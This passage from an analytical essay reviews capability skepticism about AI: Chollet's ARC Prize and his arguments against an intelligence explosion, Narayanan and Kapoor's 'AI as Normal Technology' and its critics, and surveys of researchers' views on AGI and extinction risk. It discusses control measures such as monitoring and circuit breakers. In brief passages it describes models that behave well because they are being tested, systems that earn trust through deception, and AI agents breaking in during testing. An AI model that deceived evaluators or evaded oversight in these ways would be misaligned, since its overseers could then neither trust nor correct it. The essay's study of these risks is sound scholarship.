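A defender of Chollet could answer that Astra still needs a vast amount of training before it plays a single game. ARC Prize counts only the moves Astra makes in the game, and by that measure it is more efficient than most people. Chollet's formula also counts everything it learned earlier. That earlier training matters for deciding whether Astra is intelligent in Chollet's sense, but much less for safety, because a system that was trained inefficiently can do just as much harm.

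In 2025 Chollet said he had cut his estimate of the time left until general AI from about ten years to five, because models could now adapt to problems they had not seen. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans a fourth test, on inventing new ideas, for early 2027. In 2024 Chollet proposed that the tests can stop when nobody can think of tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI, because general AI will then have arrived.

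### Chollet against the intelligence explosion

In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, Chollet rejected Good's idea that a machine able to improve itself would leave people far behind. He argued that no intelligence is fully general, since every mind suits a particular body and environment. He also argued that a brain is only one part of what makes someone capable, because people with exceptionally high IQs rarely transform the world and most human ability lies in books, tools and institutions. He added that science already improves itself, since its discoveries give scientists better instruments and computers. Yet he thought scientific progress had stayed roughly steady while the number of scientists grew exponentially, because each discovery is harder than the last.

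Yudkowsky replied within weeks. He argued that human brains evolved for life on the savannah and still got people to the moon, while chimpanzees gained nothing comparable from living in the same world. This is a strong objection to the claim about specialised minds, since a machine could be much better than people at most things that matter without being good at everything.

Chollet's argument about science is harder to dismiss, because faster thinking does not speed up every part of research. If experiments take 20 percent of a project's time, even instant thought would make the project only five times faster. But that speedup would still fit ten years of AI research into two, which would leave people very little time to react. His argument is a good reason to doubt an intelligence explosion within days, but a much weaker reason to feel safe. ARC Prize itself is now considering how to test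 AI for recursive self-improvement.

The danger Chollet put first came from programs that already existed, which he considered far less intelligent than the people they influenced. In *What Worries Me about AI* (2018), he described how a social network chooses what each user sees, observes how they react and adjusts its next choice. A program that does this for billions of people can learn to change what they believe, and a company or government could set its goal. He wanted users to be able to see and choose the goals of the programs that select their news.

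## AI as normal technology: doubt about effects rather than abilities

Chollet's point that faster thinking does not speed up the slow parts of research applies to the rest of the economy too. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, based *AI as Normal Technology* on a similar idea. The Knight First Amendment Institute published the paper in April 2025. The year before, they had published *AI Snake Oil*, a book about AI that does not work as advertised. In the paper, they accepted that AI's capabilities would probably increase indefinitely, but doubted that the world would change as quickly as the models, or that a very capable system would end up with power over people.

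The word "normal" has caused a lot of confusion. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) use it to argue against people who treat AI as something like a separate species, and they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they admit that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. Most capability skeptics lower the first factor in the formula for priority, the chance that a dangerous capability will exist. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly leave that factor unchanged and lower the second, the chance that such a capability would cause harm if it existed.

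### Why effects lag behind methods

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages, each with its own speed limit: the invention of methods, such as language models; the development of products that use them; and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Their main example is electricity, whose gains hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners who installed electric power saved little until they rearranged their buildings around production lines, and they also had to hire and train people differently.

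Product development can also be slow. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades because developers could put more cars on the road only as fast as safety allowed. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two causes of delay. Developers have to wait for a system to encounter real failures it can learn from, and people may not want to be test subjects. Models also can't simply read much of what an organisation knows, because it isn't written down.

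For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor distrust test scores as a guide to AI's effects. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests memorised law, and drafting a legal argument is harder to mark.

If effects take decades, governments have time to observe and correct them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want regulators to focus more on how people use AI in each industry and less on how fast the models improve. They also infer that the benefits will not arrive automatically, so they want governments to pay for training, publish more data and clarify who is liable when something goes wrong.

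### Power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor think the thing to measure is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than "intelligence". Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because of better tools and knowledge. On this view, loss of control takes two steps. Greater capability first gives an AI system more power, and the powerful system then escapes control. Narayanan and Kapoor would prevent the first step by limiting what any system can do on its own, whereas people who fear superintelligence usually expect that step to happen and rely on alignment to prevent the second.

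Engineers already have many ways to do this. They can audit a system before using it, monitor it afterwards, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. Following the principle of least privilege, they can give it access only to what its task requires. They can also make its actions reversible, or have a simpler and more reliable system oversee it. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every action, since the approver soon starts approving actions without checking them. They expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it, much as factory workers now supervise machines.

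The argument about control still includes a doubt about abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor write that control is much more tractable if AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people using AI. Chess does not meet that condition, because a person with a chess program can hardly do better than play its moves. They think few important tasks are like chess, and they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

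The 2026 critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that chess is less of an exception than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. They attribute the computer's advantage in chess to speed, but the critique points out that proving theorems isn't mainly a matter of speed, and that AI had begun to prove results that people had failed to prove for years. That objection has become stronger since. Circuit breakers can still be useful, but a supervisor who cannot follow a system's reasoning has to rely on safeguards that don't require understanding it.

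### Accidents and arms races

Narayanan and Kapoor place responsibility for ordinary accidents on the companies that build and use AI. They expect the market to punish unreliable products in many cases and want regulation to cover the rest. An arms race is a harder problem because a careful company may lose to a careless one. They argue that steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers once competed in the same way, and that such races end when regulation makes companies bear the costs of their poor safety.

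Narayanan and Kapoor's modern example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, led the field, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and was about to shut down, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Social media companies, by contrast, competed to make their feeds more dependent on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act, partly because it is hard to show that a feed caused a particular harm. Since some future uses of AI will resemble self-driving cars and others social media, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to collect evidence early.

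Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about races between countries, and compare AI with nuclear power instead of nuclear weapons. A country that runs its reactors carelessly suffers most of the damage itself, so it has little reason to compete by cutting safety. But a software failure can spread across borders immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI, which they say needs a separate analysis. It is still a large omission, because military rivalry would give governments the strongest reason to accept risks.

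### Misuse and misalignment

Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this defence to remain weak, because whether a request is harmful depends on facts the model does not have. Someone who wants to trick a company's employee might ask a model to collect public information about the staff and then to write a friendly email. Each request looks innocent, and only the attacker knows that they are parts of one attack. So they would put the main defences where the attack arrives, in email filters, browsers, operating systems and staff training. They also want defenders to have good models, since a model that refuses to look for software flaws cannot help someone who is trying to fix them.

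Email fraud is a favourable example because defenders see many attacks and can learn from them, whereas a new virus might give them only one chance. In biology, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the obstacles that remain once an attacker has the information, since the attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Governments can screen orders for synthetic biology and track dangerous materials, whether or not the attacker used AI. These are good measures, but practical skill is less of an obstacle if models can teach it, so how much protection remains depends on what the models can do.

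Narayanan and Kapoor's treatment of misalignment is the most contentious part of their argument. In the standard thought experiment, a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources to do so. They answer that nobody would give such a machine important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, they argue, it would fail early, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

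Granting trust gradually works for a system that fails openly, but not for one that behaves well because it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models. They call it "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to look for deception, and defences elsewhere would limit the damage if they missed it. This is a reasonable programme of work, but it is less reassuring as a reason for ranking the risk low, because gradual trust was supposed to be the protection and a system can earn trust through deception.

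Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They mean that its true probability may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid's path was already fixed, and further measurements settled whether it would hit. They contrast this with nuclear war, because further observation probably won't settle whether one will happen. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that the danger from AI also depends on countless future decisions, which makes it more like nuclear war. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, Yampolskiy's point that safety methods may take a long time to develop also applies to speculative risks.

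The risks that "AI as Normal Technology" ranks highest are inequality, mass job losses in some occupations, surveillance, the decline of the free press and the concentration of power. People and organisations can cause all of these by using AI for their own ends, as factory owners used machines for theirs in the Industrial Revolution.

### Resilience over nonproliferation

Resilience is society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. Nonproliferation means restricting who can have powerful AI, for example by licensing developers, controlling chip exports or banning open models. Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers cannot simply compromise between the two, because measures against one danger can make another worse. Keeping advanced AI in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power, which is one of the harms they most expect from normal technology.

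"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that nonproliferation probably wouldn't work. The techniques are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become steadily more intrusive. Nonproliferation would also create single points of failure. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows, and a flaw in a model that everybody relied on could cause similarly widespread damage.

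Most of the alternative policies Narayanan and Kapoor propose would help however AI develops. These include more technical expertise in government, early warning systems, reports of AI incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and support for the press and for fair labour markets. They concede that a smaller group of proposals, namely open models, wide access to AI for defenders, and several regulators instead of one, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course.

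Kapoor and Narayanan gave their fullest defence of this policy in May 2026, after the journalist Derek Thompson accepted their view of jobs but not of safety. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they explain that the two views rest on different grounds. Jobs change slowly because organisations do, but an attacker does not have to wait for any organisation to adopt AI. The risk of misuse depends on the balance between offence and defence, meaning whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

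Kapoor and Narayanan use the history of software security to argue that defenders can gain the advantage over attackers. Automated tools that find flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders made them standard because they had better access to their own systems. During the transition, though, 15-year-olds could for a time bring down major websites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk again, and want funding to test their systems and reward people who report flaws.

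"AI as Normal Technology" estimates that open models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones, so nonproliferation would delay the spread of advanced capabilities by only a few months. The paper also raises the concern that restrictions will grow. In the 1990s, the US government limited exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, before courts and officials reversed the policy. Encryption then became the basis of online banking and commerce.

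A few months could be valuable, though, if defenders used them. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. They also say that governments have done so little for resilience because it requires coordinating many agencies, passing new laws and sustaining funding, all of which the American federal government does badly. These obstacles are a problem for their own policy. In slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan had summed up preparedness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track." If that work is not getting done, the case for slowing the spread of dangerous capabilities becomes stronger, even if only as a stopgap.

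### Faster adoption, fewer bottlenecks and earlier harm

About 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor call this comparison misleading, because computers were expensive and many people use chatbots only occasionally. *AI is Not Normal Technology* responds that better comparisons are search engines, social media and smartphones, which spread within years. By contrast, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel writes in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) that people are taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable".

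AI can spread quickly among individuals and slowly through institutions, since trying a chatbot takes a minute and reorganising a hospital takes years. Even *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about the labour market in 2035. The important exception is software, where some programmers now write very little code by hand. Fast adoption matters more there than in most industries because software companies build AI.

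This leads to the objection that AI will remove the bottlenecks itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, and warns that full recursive self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, in which Kapoor and Narayanan discuss two agents that failed a test of such research, answers with Amdahl's law, the general form of Chollet's point. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole project speeds up by

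$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If AI makes half the work on a project a hundred times faster, the whole project becomes only about twice as fast. If it speeds up 99 percent of the work that much, the project becomes about 50 times as fast. So this arithmetic is reassuring only if a good part of the work stays slow, and Kapoor and Narayanan say that nobody yet knows which bottlenecks will last.

Narayanan and Kapoor's second answer is that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system. A model cannot get a bank account or permission to run a clinical trial by redesigning itself. But people can give it those things, and competition rewards companies that do so.

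The objection about early harm seems to me the most damaging, because events have supported it. The same guide states that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it, but the 2026 break-ins by AI agents happened while developers were still testing the agents. The damage was limited, but it did not depend on wide adoption, and much worse damage would not either. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe their scenario as the median outcome. A median is useful for planning schools and job training, but someone preparing for a catastrophe needs to know about the worst few percent of outcomes. They decline to estimate how likely those outcomes are because, they argue, there are no similar past events or reliable models to base a number on. Yet they still rank the risks, which requires some judgement of how likely each one is.

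### Watters and the refusal of "normal"

Some critics think Narayanan and Kapoor concede too much to the industry. Audrey Watters (2026), who writes about technology in education, asked in her 23 November talk *Refusing "Normal Technology"* what had changed between "snake oil" and "normal". She suspects that people had become used to the deception, and does not think AI had begun to work as advertised. She also rejects warnings of extinction because she thinks they exaggerate what AI can do and ignore society's ability to respond.

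She mainly objects that "normal" suggests technology advances without anyone choosing it. She draws on the historian David Noble, who argued that military and corporate interests shaped industrial automation in post-war America while its engineers presented themselves as neutral. If people see AI as simply the next technology, they argue about how to adapt to it and forget that they could refuse it.

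This reading of Narayanan and Kapoor is partly unfair, because they deny that technology determines its own future and never meant "normal" to mean mundane. But Watters is right that their advice is mostly about how to adopt AI well and offers little help to a school deciding whether to adopt it at all. Her case would be stronger if it did not also depend on AI failing to work, since a school may have good reasons to refuse a system that works.

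### STABL

On 10 November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan founded the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), a non-profit research organisation, with the AI policy researcher Rishi Bommasani. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) places STABL on a chart whose two axes are how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks. Many heads of AI companies, and some of their fiercest critics, take only the potential seriously. Others take only the bottlenecks seriously and try to protect existing institutions from change, and Watters would roughly fall in this group. STABL aims to take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously.

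Kapoor and colleagues use the example of medicine, where believers in superintelligence expect it to cure nearly all diseases quickly and skeptics reply that clinical trials take years. They agree with the skeptics but also want to ask whether trials could be faster, perhaps with more testing by computer simulation. This complicates the earlier argument, in which slow institutions were part of the reason to expect time to notice and correct mistakes. A lab that helps speed up those institutions therefore has to show each time that it isn't removing a protection along with the delay.

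The founders expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. They plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement with regular tests on long, messy tasks, because they think the usual tests favour work that is easy to check. They also plan to study AI's effects on jobs and institutions. They treat alignment as one defence among several and write that resilience, "the most neglected component today, must become central".

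Narayanan and Kapoor's main priority, resilience, has therefore hardly depended on forecasting slow progress in AI itself. They put it first in 2025 and still do, and people with other forecasts support it too. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* also compares AI with electricity and calls for a "resilience ecosystem", although it describes AI as moving at unprecedented speed. Uncertainty is reason enough for much of this work. Narayanan and Kapoor, who have since written a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo, point out that his 2021 predictions were remarkably accurate about AI's abilities and much worse about its social effects.

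Kapoor and colleagues' opposition to nonproliferation relies mainly on one forecast. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, which would mean restrictions make little sense. Their low ranking of misalignment depends more directly on what AI will be able to do. In 2025 they said their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself. By July 2026 Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, was defending it "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, though he was not particularly worried about that. STABL's founders recommended open models in 2025 on the condition that policymakers stay ready to change course, and they will have reason to reconsider that support if STABL's tests show that AI can do open-ended research after all.

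## What surveys show about belief in general AI and worries about AI

The best-known skeptics may not be typical of AI researchers, most of whom have never published an opinion about general AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analyses 4,260 completed questionnaires from a survey in the summer of 2024, which invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020. Of the respondents, 51 percent agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24 percent disagreed and 25 percent chose "neither".

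O'Donovan and colleagues also asked people to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI. They sorted the 3,718 answers into 51 categories and compared people who thought AGI inevitable with people who did not:

| Main worry | AGI is inevitable | AGI is not inevitable |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk or alignment | 5% | 1% |
| Privacy | 5% | 2% |
| Hype | 2% | 10% |

The first row matches what the formula for priority would predict. The gap over hype follows partly from the belief itself, since someone who thinks AGI is not coming will regard confident announcements of it as hype. The gap over privacy is harder to explain, because loss of privacy is a present harm and doubting AGI does not make it less serious. The question's format may explain some of that gap. People were supposed to name a single worry, so the extra answers about hype had to replace answers about something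 else.

The 5 and 1 percent probably apply to existential risk and alignment separately. If they covered both together, the people who answered "neither" would have to be much more worried than the believers to produce the overall totals. Even so, roughly nine in ten believers named something other than existential risk or alignment.

Believers were also significantly more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so believing that AI can become general doesn't simply make people cautious. They may expect general AI to bring greater benefits, such as curing diseases or making people rich, as well as greater harms. Some may also think that slowing down is pointless if AGI is coming anyway.

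The word "inevitable" makes the results harder to interpret. Somebody who expects AGI in 300 years can agree that it is inevitable. Somebody who expects it in five years unless governments ban it should disagree, and so counts as a non-believer despite possibly being extremely worried. O'Donovan and colleagues also left AGI undefined, so the answers reflect how respondents understood the term as well as their views about technology and politics.

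### Why a top worry does not measure concern

Existential risk came up in 3.4 percent of the answers, malicious use in 10.6 percent, and misinformation in 8.8 percent. O'Donovan and colleagues called this a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative, long-term risks. They concluded that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal" technology in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

The question doesn't support that conclusion, because it records only each researcher's top concern. Suppose every researcher rated their concern about misinformation at 9 out of 10 and their concern about extinction at 8. They would all name misinformation, and extinction's share would be zero. A small share shows that few people put a risk first, but not whether the others think it trivial or nearly as bad as their first choice.

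Surveys that let people rate several risks suggest that people worry about several at once. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey by the research organisation AI Impacts, 1,345 researchers rated eleven possible problems. Among them, 86 percent said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, 73 percent said the same of dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and 71 percent said so of worsening economic inequality. Each of the eleven problems drew that level of concern from more than 30 percent of researchers.

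Experts can rank AI risks differently when they pick their top worries than when they rate severity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts who picked the three risks that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Only 26.8 percent picked the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth by number of picks but twentieth out of 24 by severity. Part of the difference may arise because the experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, but picked their top three from the whole list.

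The 3.4 percent figure also depends on how O'Donovan's team categorized the answers. They had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0 percent), general fears about safety (1.6 percent) and human disempowerment (1.0 percent). One answer in the safety category was that AGI is approaching and "we are not ready in terms of safety". Some answers fell into several categories, so the combined share for these four and the 3.4 percent category is between 4 and 12 percent. At the upper end, it would be the largest worry in the survey.

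### A controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* asked more directly about the reasons for skepticism. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10 percent) took part. O'Donovan's team had left AGI undefined, but Field defined it as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

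Field found that beliefs about AI tended to form two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a badly behaved one, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. LeCun and Russell's dispute over the coffee robot was largely about the same beliefs.

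Forty-two percent of respondents agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, but agreement varied by group. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 3.18, people in industry 2.93 and safety researchers 1.86. Safety researchers were also the most confident that existing methods can produce AGI, though only 27 percent of all respondents agreed. But the safety researchers' averages seem to come from just seven people, since each average is a whole number of sevenths. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme in which Field was doing this research.

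Some respondents who believed AGI is distant still thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 77 percent agreed that researchers should be concerned, at least 19 percent must have agreed with both statements, assuming nobody skipped either. They may have had in mind catastrophes that do not require AGI, such as the misuse of narrower systems.

Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the literature on AI safety. Only 21 percent of respondents said they knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, about 16 percent knew a little, and 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard of it. In his summary, Field mistakenly gives the 21 percent as the share who had heard of it. Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the link was weak. The correlation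 was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion.

### Doubting current methods without dismissing catastrophe

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, surveyed 327 natural language processing (NLP) researchers, about 5 percent of those eligible, in May and June 2022. ChatGPT had not yet been released, and the field's argument over stochastic parrots was at its height. The respondents split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, with 51 percent agreeing. Those who agreed were more likely to think that recent work was a significant step towards AGI (a correlation of 0.42).

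Overall, 57 percent of respondents saw progress towards AGI, and 58 percent thought AGI should be a significant priority for their field. Among those who thought it should be a priority, 74 percent saw progress towards it, compared with 37 percent of the others.

The link between skepticism and a lack of fear was much weaker. Only 17 percent thought that scaling up existing techniques would solve practically any important problem in language technology, but 36 percent found it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. So about half or more of those who found a catastrophe plausible doubted that scaling was enough. Some respondents objected that AI does not make decisions, and others said they would have agreed if the comparison had been less extreme.

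Michael and colleagues also looked for groups of answers that tended to go together. One group combined concern about AGI with the beliefs that training large models has a worrying carbon footprint and that releasing an easily misused system is unethical. If worry about AGI displaced worry about present harms, one would expect people concerned about AGI to be less likely to hold the other two beliefs. Another group combined the belief that most work in the field is of dubious scientific value with the belief that a catastrophe is plausible. Someone who thinks researchers do not understand their own systems has reason to believe both. Each group explained only about 5 percent of the variation in the answers, so these are weak tendencies rather than evidence of distinct camps of researchers.

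AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people for its report on the future of AI research. Two-thirds were academics, and about a fifth were students. In the survey, 76 percent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about, and only slightly more than 55 percent took the questions on reasoning, so the 76 percent figure may be based on far fewer than 475 people.

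According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 70 percent of respondents opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms exist, which fits their doubts about scaling. But 82 percent wanted any privately developed AGI to be under public control. If the same people answered the questions about scaling and public control, at least 58 percent doubted that current methods would produce AGI and still wanted public control of it. In O'Donovan's survey, two-thirds of the researchers wanted the people who create AI systems to be responsible for the systems' effects.

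### The 5 percent chance of extinction

The most widely reported figure about researchers' fears comes from AI Impacts. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 authors of papers from six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. It asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species, and it randomly assigned people to one of three versions of the question:

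| Version | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Caused by human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Caused by future AI advances within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way that advances in AI could cause extinction, so the second probability should not be higher than the first. Respondents seem to have reacted to the mention of losing control more than they estimated a probability. The answers still show that many researchers do not regard the danger as absurd.

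Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take part in the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who fear doom. In particular, some required respondents to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task will eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most respondents had carefully analyzed the risk.

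His objection about the assumption is right for one of the questions, which had respondents assume that such machines would exist and estimate how good or bad their long-run effects would be. The median answer gave a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Someone who thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that the machines will ever exist should lower that to 1 percent. In the formula for priority, this question covers only the second factor, while capability skeptics dispute the first. But the three questions in the table did not include this assumption, and their medians were no lower.

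Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied to this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so fear of extinction could hardly have affected who opened it. About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people could have quit over the questions about extinction. Among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median was also 5 percent, so committed safety researchers do not account for the figure.

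That last point answers the charge of bias well, but it strengthens Dietterich's other complaint, because people who can't remember ever thinking about a subject haven't analysed it carefully. Grace grants that the forecasts are unreliable and that some respondents may have had catastrophes other than extinction in mind. She also mentions another study in which people gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of very unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning. She doubts that this effect would hold up widely, partly because people who have thought hard about AI give similar or slightly higher numbers.

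The survey is more useful for understanding researchers' priorities than for estimating probabilities. Seventy percent of respondents wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more, and 54 percent called alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents generally did not think that working on alignment today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. A researcher can take a danger seriously and still doubt that anyone can do much about it yet, as Ng did.

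### Separate communities

Margaret Mitchell, one of the two ethics researchers who left Google in the dispute over the Stochastic Parrots paper, complained to Scientific American that the AI Impacts survey had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. The omission matters if the people who attend those conferences are a separate group with different worries.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the separation between AI safety and AI ethics research using 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled papers as safety or ethics by their vocabulary, using terms such as "loss of control" and "reward hacking" for safety, and "algorithmic bias" and "surveillance technology" for ethics. They then traced co-authorship and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were within one community.

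That figure overstates how separate the communities are. Among authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51 percent had used vocabulary from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also counted the pairs of specialists connected by a chain of at most five collaborations. Of the pairs with one specialist from each field, 16.9 percent were connected, compared with the 21.5 percent expected if field labels were assigned at random. Pairs of safety specialists were connected more often than these mixed pairs, at 23.6 percent, but pairs of ethics specialists were connected slightly less often, at 15.0 percent.

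Roytburg and Miller also warn that the link between the fields depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest routes between the fields. But the figure was still 52.9 percent when the field labels were shuffled, so this network would depend heavily on a few prolific people even if there were no divide, as most networks of researchers do.

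The safety and ethics literatures differ more clearly in subject. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers. The share about safety rose from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, overtaking ethics. Only 11 percent of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of the ethics papers, and none of the safety papers named Black communities. Some of that gap follows from the definitions, because each paper went into a single class and ethics was the class for harms to people and groups. A paper mainly about such harms would rarely have counted as safety.

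None of this measures what researchers believe about general AI. They could write a paper about protecting chatbots from malicious instructions, or study biased hiring software, whether they think general AI is impossible or expect it next year.

### What the correlations cannot show

Expecting AGI may lead researchers to worry about losing control of it, but the worry may also come first. Researchers who already worry about losing control may pay more attention to signs that AGI is near, or join a group where everyone expects it. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that their comparison shows only a difference in proportions and cannot establish a cause.

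Gender may also affect both beliefs. In the survey of language researchers, 58 percent of men and 37 percent of women thought that a text-only model could understand language, while 51 percent of men and 78 percent of women thought the carbon footprint of large models should be a major concern. These differences would produce a weak link between doubting that models understand language and worrying about their carbon footprint, even if neither belief influenced the other.

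Selection bias is harder to correct for, because most people never reply. Only about 4 percent of the people O'Donovan's team invited were included in the analysis. Volunteers can differ greatly from the people they are meant to represent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience of an event at Harvard gave a median answer of around 50 percent to a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' question.

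Selection can even create a correlation among respondents that does not exist in the whole group. Imagine 400 researchers, of whom half are excited about general AI and half are worried about present harms, with no connection between the two, so that each of the four combinations has 100 people. Suppose 10 percent of those who are excited, worried or both reply, but only 2 percent of those who are neither. Then 10 of the 20 excited respondents are worried, compared with 10 of the 12 others. Respondents who are not excited about general AI would therefore seem much more worried about present harms.

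People also choose whether to enter the field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys of experts may include too many people who are optimistic about AI's potential. People who think the field is hopeless, or too dangerous to take part in, are less likely to have written the papers that get researchers invited to these surveys.

Researchers' answers also vary with where they work. In O'Donovan's survey, researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and almost none of them named environmental damage. Michael and colleagues found that 82 percent of academics but only 58 percent of people in industry thought private firms had too much influence on the field. These answers fit the employers' interests, but financial interest alone would not explain why company researchers were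 also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7 percent versus 4 percent) and slightly more likely to name job losses. They may see more of the exaggeration firsthand. A single survey also cannot separate the effect of working for a company from the views that led someone to take the job.

The best way to test whether one belief causes another is to change the first and measure the second. Field tried something close to this by randomly giving respondents one of four short texts and asking about their beliefs before and after. Three of the texts were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. The respondents' beliefs hardly changed. If skepticism came mainly from unfamiliarity with the arguments, as he suggests, the warnings should have had more effect. But only 87 people got past this stage, about twenty per text, and a few minutes of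 reading is a weak test of beliefs formed over years.

AI Impacts' surveys of 2022 and 2023, conducted before and after ChatGPT's success, provide a larger but cruder test of whether researchers worry more when they expect human-level AI sooner. Between the two surveys, the median date by which researchers gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance moved from 2060 to 2047. The median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment stayed at 5 percent, but that question had no deadline, so an earlier date need not have raised the answer. An earlier date should still have made safety research more urgent, yet the share of researchers who wanted to give it more priority rose only slightly.

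## How the forecasts fared

Nobody will be able to check for a long time whether the researchers who moved their forecast for human-level AI from 2060 to 2047 were right, but the dates of some other forecasts have already passed. Readers can score a forecast only if it includes a date and a test, as in "An AI system will reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025." "Deep learning is hitting a wall" includes neither, which is partly why Marcus and his critics still argue about it.

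### How much one surprise should count

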